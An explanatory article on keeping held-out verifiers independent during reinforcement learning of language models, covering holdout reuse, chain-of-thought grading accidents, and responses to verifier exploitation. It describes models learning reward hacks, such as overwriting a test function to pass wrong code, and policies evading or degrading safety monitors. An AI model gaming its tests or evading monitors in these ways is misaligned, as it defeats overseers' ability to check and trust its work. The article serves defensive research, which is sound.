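A developer who finds that a policy exploits its training verifier might discard the policy, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward. Each of these actions uses the held-out verifier's verdicts to shape the next policy, so the verifier becomes a less independent judge of that policy. How much independence it loses depends on how the developer uses the verdicts.

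### Discarding failures or training against the check

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, 90 of which pass, and 900 produce misaligned models, 90 of which also pass. A developer who tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails will therefore end up with an aligned model half the time, compared with 10% of the time without the test. This takes five or six training runs on average, because only 18% of models pass.

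Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. If a small change to the parameters can make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned, training is likely to make that change. Almost every model then passes, but the share that is aligned may still be 10%.

Discarding works better here because it picks among models that training produced without regard to the test, so the test's original error rates still apply. But the 50% figure also assumes that each idea has its own independent chance of success. In practice, the ideas probably come from people who talk to one another and apply to similar models, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Each failure is then evidence that none of them works:

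| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance it is aligned if ideas are independent | Chance it is aligned if all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1% |

Discarding models that fail also achieves little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas lead to an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Requiring models to pass five such tests would raise the figure to 24% if the tests' errors were independent, but tests often share errors, as the correlations among model judges showed.

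Training on the test can also be the better choice. The odds that a model is aligned, given that it passed, are

(odds before the test) × (share of aligned models that pass) / (share of misaligned models that pass).

In the original example, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or a 50% chance. Training on the test can change both the odds before the test and the two pass rates. If it made every model pass, the test would no longer provide information. But if it also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a better chance of getting an aligned model than the 50% from discarding failures, and would need only one run. This is most plausible early in training, when the model is not yet capable enough to pass by deception.

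On this view, measures used in training and measures used for validation differ only in degree. Ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with passing a given check, so few checks are completely separate from training. This applies strongly to verifiers, because a stricter verifier rewards the task itself more accurately. When Helff and colleagues used their renamed check as the reward, for example, the shortcuts it was designed to catch did not spread. But once a verifier becomes the reward, passing it is much weaker evidence about whether the policy has found another shortcut.

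### How choosing the best score inflates it

Developers often compare held-out scores and keep the best policy, which favours policies whose scores are high by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what a sample of 1,000 responses gives. The largest of the 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the best score is about 2.8 points too high. The inflation would be 1.7 points with 5 checkpoints and 3.8 with 100. If the chosen checkpoint's score under the training verifier is not also inflated, the gap between its two scores will look too small by the same amount.

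The inflation is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. If the errors in the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to 1.4 points. Scoring the top-scoring checkpoint again on new tasks removes the inflation, provided the developer reports the new score whatever it is.

Choosing the policy with the highest held-out score can also select one that makes more of the mistakes the held-out verifier accepts. Testing on new tasks with the same verifier would not expose these mistakes, as is also true of the training verifier.

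Even so, selection optimizes against a verifier far less than training does. Choosing one of 20 policies conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the held-out verifier. The 500-step training run described earlier used 256,000 verdicts from its training verifier, each conveying up to one bit. The comparison is crude because many of those verdicts are redundant, but it helps explain why a developer can compare a few policies on a held-out verifier without making the verifier useless.

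### Reusing the same held-out tasks

When each decision depends on earlier scores, small amounts of luck can add up. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data with nothing to learn. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a minimum size, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. On new data with random labels, any classifier should be right about half the time, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples. Each feature it used had a slight chance correlation with the held-out labels, and combining 500 features added these correlations together.

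Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out data:

1. The developer asks for the average of some measure between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates the average on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, it returns the training average.
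4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The developer therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out data as long as the two averages agree. In the same experiment with random labels, the accuracy Thresholdout reported stayed close to the true 50%.

The proof allows any other estimate in place of the training average. A developer could use the training verifier's score minus the gap measured before training, so that the algorithm would reveal the held-out score only if the gap changed noticeably.

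The guarantee holds only if the held-out examples are drawn independently from one distribution and the developer sees them only through the algorithm. The paper's theorem also requires about 55 million examples for 100 queries, a budget of 10 and a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout's answers.

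A simpler method from the same paper by Dwork and colleagues is more practical for a thousand tasks. It returns only pass or fail, and limits how many failures the developer may see. With at most two failures, 20 results can form only 211 different records: one with no failures, 20 with one and 190 with two. The developer's next policy can depend on the held-out tasks only through this record, so the chance that its score on them is too high by more than a given amount is at most 211 times the chance for a policy chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a policy chosen in advance has at most a 1 in 18,000 chance of scoring more than 7 points too high on 1,000 independent tasks. Multiplying by 211 gives about 1.2%. If the developer saw the exact number of passes each time, there would be around 10⁶⁰ possible records, and the same argument would give no useful guarantee.

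In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a minimum margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team cannot learn from small fluctuations.

One version sets the step automatically at s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the two submissions' results. If two policies get different verdicts on 200 of 1,000 tasks, the new one has to score about 1.4 percentage points higher.

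Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder by submitting random guesses to a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, then combining the guesses that had scored well. The combination scored well above chance on an ordinary leaderboard, although it did no better than chance on new examples. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

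Repeated use is often less harmful in practice. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to re-rank 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the original leaderboard showed little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

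The Ladder also assumes independent examples, and it guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. For 20 policies and 1,000 tasks, its theorem guarantees accuracy only to within about 30 points, so the Ladder is more useful as a rule of thumb at this scale. The usual version assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five teams in a company can each query the same held-out verifier and share what they learn, the company in effect has five accounts.

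Thresholdout and the Ladder both treat the verdict on each example as correct, so they protect against an unrepresentative sample of tasks but not against the verifier's errors.

### Limiting what the training team learns

How much a query reveals depends on what the training team sees. A pass or fail against a limit chosen in advance reveals little, but an exact score lets the team tune its settings to raise that score, and the rejected responses show which behaviours the verifier catches. Someone who has read the verifier's tests or instructions may unintentionally build the same requirements into the training data. It is therefore safest for someone outside the training team to run the verifier, log every query and return only the detail needed for the decision.

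One held-out verifier can rarely serve for both development and the final result. The developer can use one verifier at a few checkpoints chosen in advance and keep another, with its own tasks, for a single run on the finished policy. If the policy fails this final check and the developer changes the training in response, that verifier becomes a development verifier and the next policy needs a new final one. New tasks are enough if the team has seen only a few scores, but the replacement should also judge responses differently if the team has studied the rejected ones.

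Kaggle combines several of these measures. It limits how often teams can submit, rounds the public scores and ranks the final entries on a separate private set. But it rounds to five decimal places, which is too fine to help. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples.

### What AI companies keep out of training

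AI companies apply the same principle to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that an automated monitor can read this reasoning and flag possible misbehaviour. The reasoning may reveal an intention that training discourages the model from showing in its output. If the reasoning also affected the reward, training could remove signs of misbehaviour from the reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour itself.

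OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but has disclosed that it accidentally did so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could predict the models' behaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

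Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

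A developer with a policy of keeping something out of training also has to check that the software follows it. One way is to put a unique string into the material that should stay out, then search for that string in everything the graders receive. The same method works for a held-out verifier's tasks, tests and verdicts.

Training can change a model's chain of thought even when the chain of thought is not graded, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models does not appear to make the reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, but a developer cannot assume that this result holds for another model or another check.

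### Checks that weaken without being trained on

An experiment published in July 2026 tested whether training against one detector weakens others that never affect the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems with a visible test that a hard-coded answer could pass. The model earned a reward for passing the test, minus a penalty that increased with a detector's suspicion score for the response.

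The experiments used six detectors. Four were language-model monitors that gave each response a suspicion score. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, and a stronger one from DeepSeek each served as two monitors, one that received only the output and one that also received the chain of thought. The other two detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so their scores could change only if the text changed. In each run with a penalty, one detector supplied the penalty and the other five were held out.

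The researchers separated two kinds of failure. A policy evades a detector if its cheating responses receive lower suspicion scores than before, so a threshold set before training misses more of them. The detector degrades if it becomes worse at telling cheating from honest responses. They measured this with d′, the difference between the average suspicion scores of cheating and honest responses, in standard deviations. If every score falls by the same amount, d′ stays the same and the developer can fix the problem by lowering the threshold, but if d′ falls to zero, no threshold works.

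Training against a weak monitor that read only the output also made cheating look less suspicious to the version that read the chain of thought, and vice versa. Training against a weak monitor seemed to degrade the probes too. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe, though the uncertainty was large. The strong monitors held up best. Policies rarely evaded them, and training against one made most of the other detectors better at recognising cheating.

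The worst example came from a run that penalised responses that the weak monitor with access to the chain of thought rated as suspicious. The corresponding strong monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, even though it was held out. The chance that it rated a random cheating response as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. It still rated cheating as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest responses as suspicious too. For a held-out verifier, this would mean more false rejections rather than more false acceptances. In the same run, the weak monitors and the probes could no longer tell cheating from honest responses at all.

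The individual estimates are unreliable. The researchers used one starting model and one set of problems, and most comparisons had few runs and wide error bars. Most detectors also lost a little accuracy in control runs with no detector in the reward, probably because the policy's responses had changed, so the penalty did not cause all of the decline. The average results on evasion and degradation include only runs in which the policy's cheating rate exceeded 10% at some point. Policies seldom fooled the strong monitors, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they do.

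It does show that a detector can become less accurate even when it is left out of the reward. The declines were usually gradual, so checking the held-out detector's errors a few times during a run gives some warning. The developer should decide in advance how many times to check and what result would stop the run. Otherwise, the developer may end up using frequent checks to find the settings with the best held-out score.

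### What to do after a failure

Before acting, the developer needs to rule out the other explanations for a gap, such as errors in the held-out verifier. If the policy really does exploit the training verifier, there are four main options:

| Response | Main cost | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the run and try another recipe | Another full run | One pass-or-fail result |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The training since then | The scores used to choose the checkpoint |
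| Repair the training verifier | Finding the fault, then retraining | The rejected responses used to find it |
| Make the stricter check the reward | Retraining with a more expensive check and building a new held-out one | The whole check |

Discarding the run keeps the held-out verifier most independent, but it helps only if the next run is likely to turn out differently. Repeating the run with a new random seed is useless if a flawed reward produces the same failure every time, as it did in an experiment with Qwen3-4B. Researchers trained the model on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, with a flaw that let a response replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. In every run that kept the flaw and had no countermeasure, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it used the exploit to pass 79% of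 the evaluation problems with wrong code.

Discarding a model that fails the verifier is most useful in small pilot runs, where the developer can test several training recipes with little compute and drop those that lead to exploitation. If four similar recipes have failed, a pass from the fifth deserves more suspicion than if that recipe had been tested first.

**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** takes the least time, and may be enough if the policy had learned most of what it would learn by then. The developer should choose the last planned checkpoint before the gap grew, rather than the one with the highest held-out score, and then measure its score on new tasks. Continuing to train from that checkpoint with the same reward will probably lead back to the same exploit. If the exploit had already become more common by then, the policy may reach it sooner than it would from the starting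 model.

**Repairing the training verifier** removes the cause, but some repairs leave the held-out verifier less informative than others. In the LeetCode example, running the tests in a separate process that the response cannot alter would block every version of the exploit, and the held-out verifier would still be useful for finding other faults. Copying the held-out tests that the policy failed into the training verifier is a much narrower fix. The policy will then pass those tests and the gap will shrink, even if it has only learned to handle those inputs.

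One precaution is to split the held-out tests into two sets before looking at any failures, then use one set to diagnose the fault and the other to judge the repaired run. Another is to estimate how much a repair can achieve, since training on more thorough tests made almost no difference in Zhang's experiment.

**Using the stricter check as the reward** is the most direct way to train the policy to stop exploiting the old one, but the stricter check also has errors. The LeetCode researchers tested how accurate such a check needs to be by adding a detector of the exploit to training. They either subtracted reward from every response the detector flagged (a penalty) or left flagged responses out of the update (screening). They ran each combination with three random seeds.

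With an exact detector, the penalty reduced the exploit to about 0% of responses, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw. The researchers were surprised by this and could not explain it. Screening was less effective because it only withheld reward from successful exploits. Responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem still earned full reward, so replacing the function still became more common.

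Less accurate detectors gave mixed results. A probe that was right about 80% of the time eliminated the exploit when used as a penalty, but the model still learned it in one of the three screening runs. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. As a penalty, it still prevented the exploit from taking over, but two of the three screening runs failed. Both uses of the judge made the model worse at programming, because the judge also flagged a lot of honest work. Across all the detectors, the exploit rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. But at the same detector accuracy, screening reduced programming ability by about 2 points less than the penalty did.

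The one penalty run that failed used a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, which missed enough exploits to keep exploiting worthwhile. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, an undetected exploit earned 3.5, and the penalty reduced the reward for a detected exploit to 0.5. An exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than most honest failures earned. A larger penalty would have removed this advantage, but it would also have punished honest responses more heavily when the detector wrongly flagged them.

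In the runs where the exploit took over, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training. There were too few runs to tell whether the policies had learned to evade the detectors. A stricter verifier may lose accuracy in the same way once it is used as the reward, so the developer should have a new held-out verifier ready before making that change.

Another proposal uses the check to train only a separate set of extra parameters, which produce a second attempt when the check flags a response. The original policy keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate, so the developer can still see them. The proposal is attractive because it also improves the final answers, but its proponents did not report a test. It also requires running the check on every response once the model is deployed, which would rule out an expensive verifier.

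If the developer understands the fault, the best choice is usually to repair the training verifier and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the exploit. This takes fewer resources than moving the whole stricter check into the reward and keeps more of that check held out. If the failures have no common cause that a repair could address, using the stricter check as the reward is more likely to help. Returning to an earlier checkpoint without changing anything else makes sense mainly when the developer needs a usable policy soon and does not plan to train it further.

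OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a combination of these responses on a larger scale. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, changed the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use. The behaviour in real use matters more than the evaluation scores, which were no longer independent evidence because OpenAI had worked to improve them.
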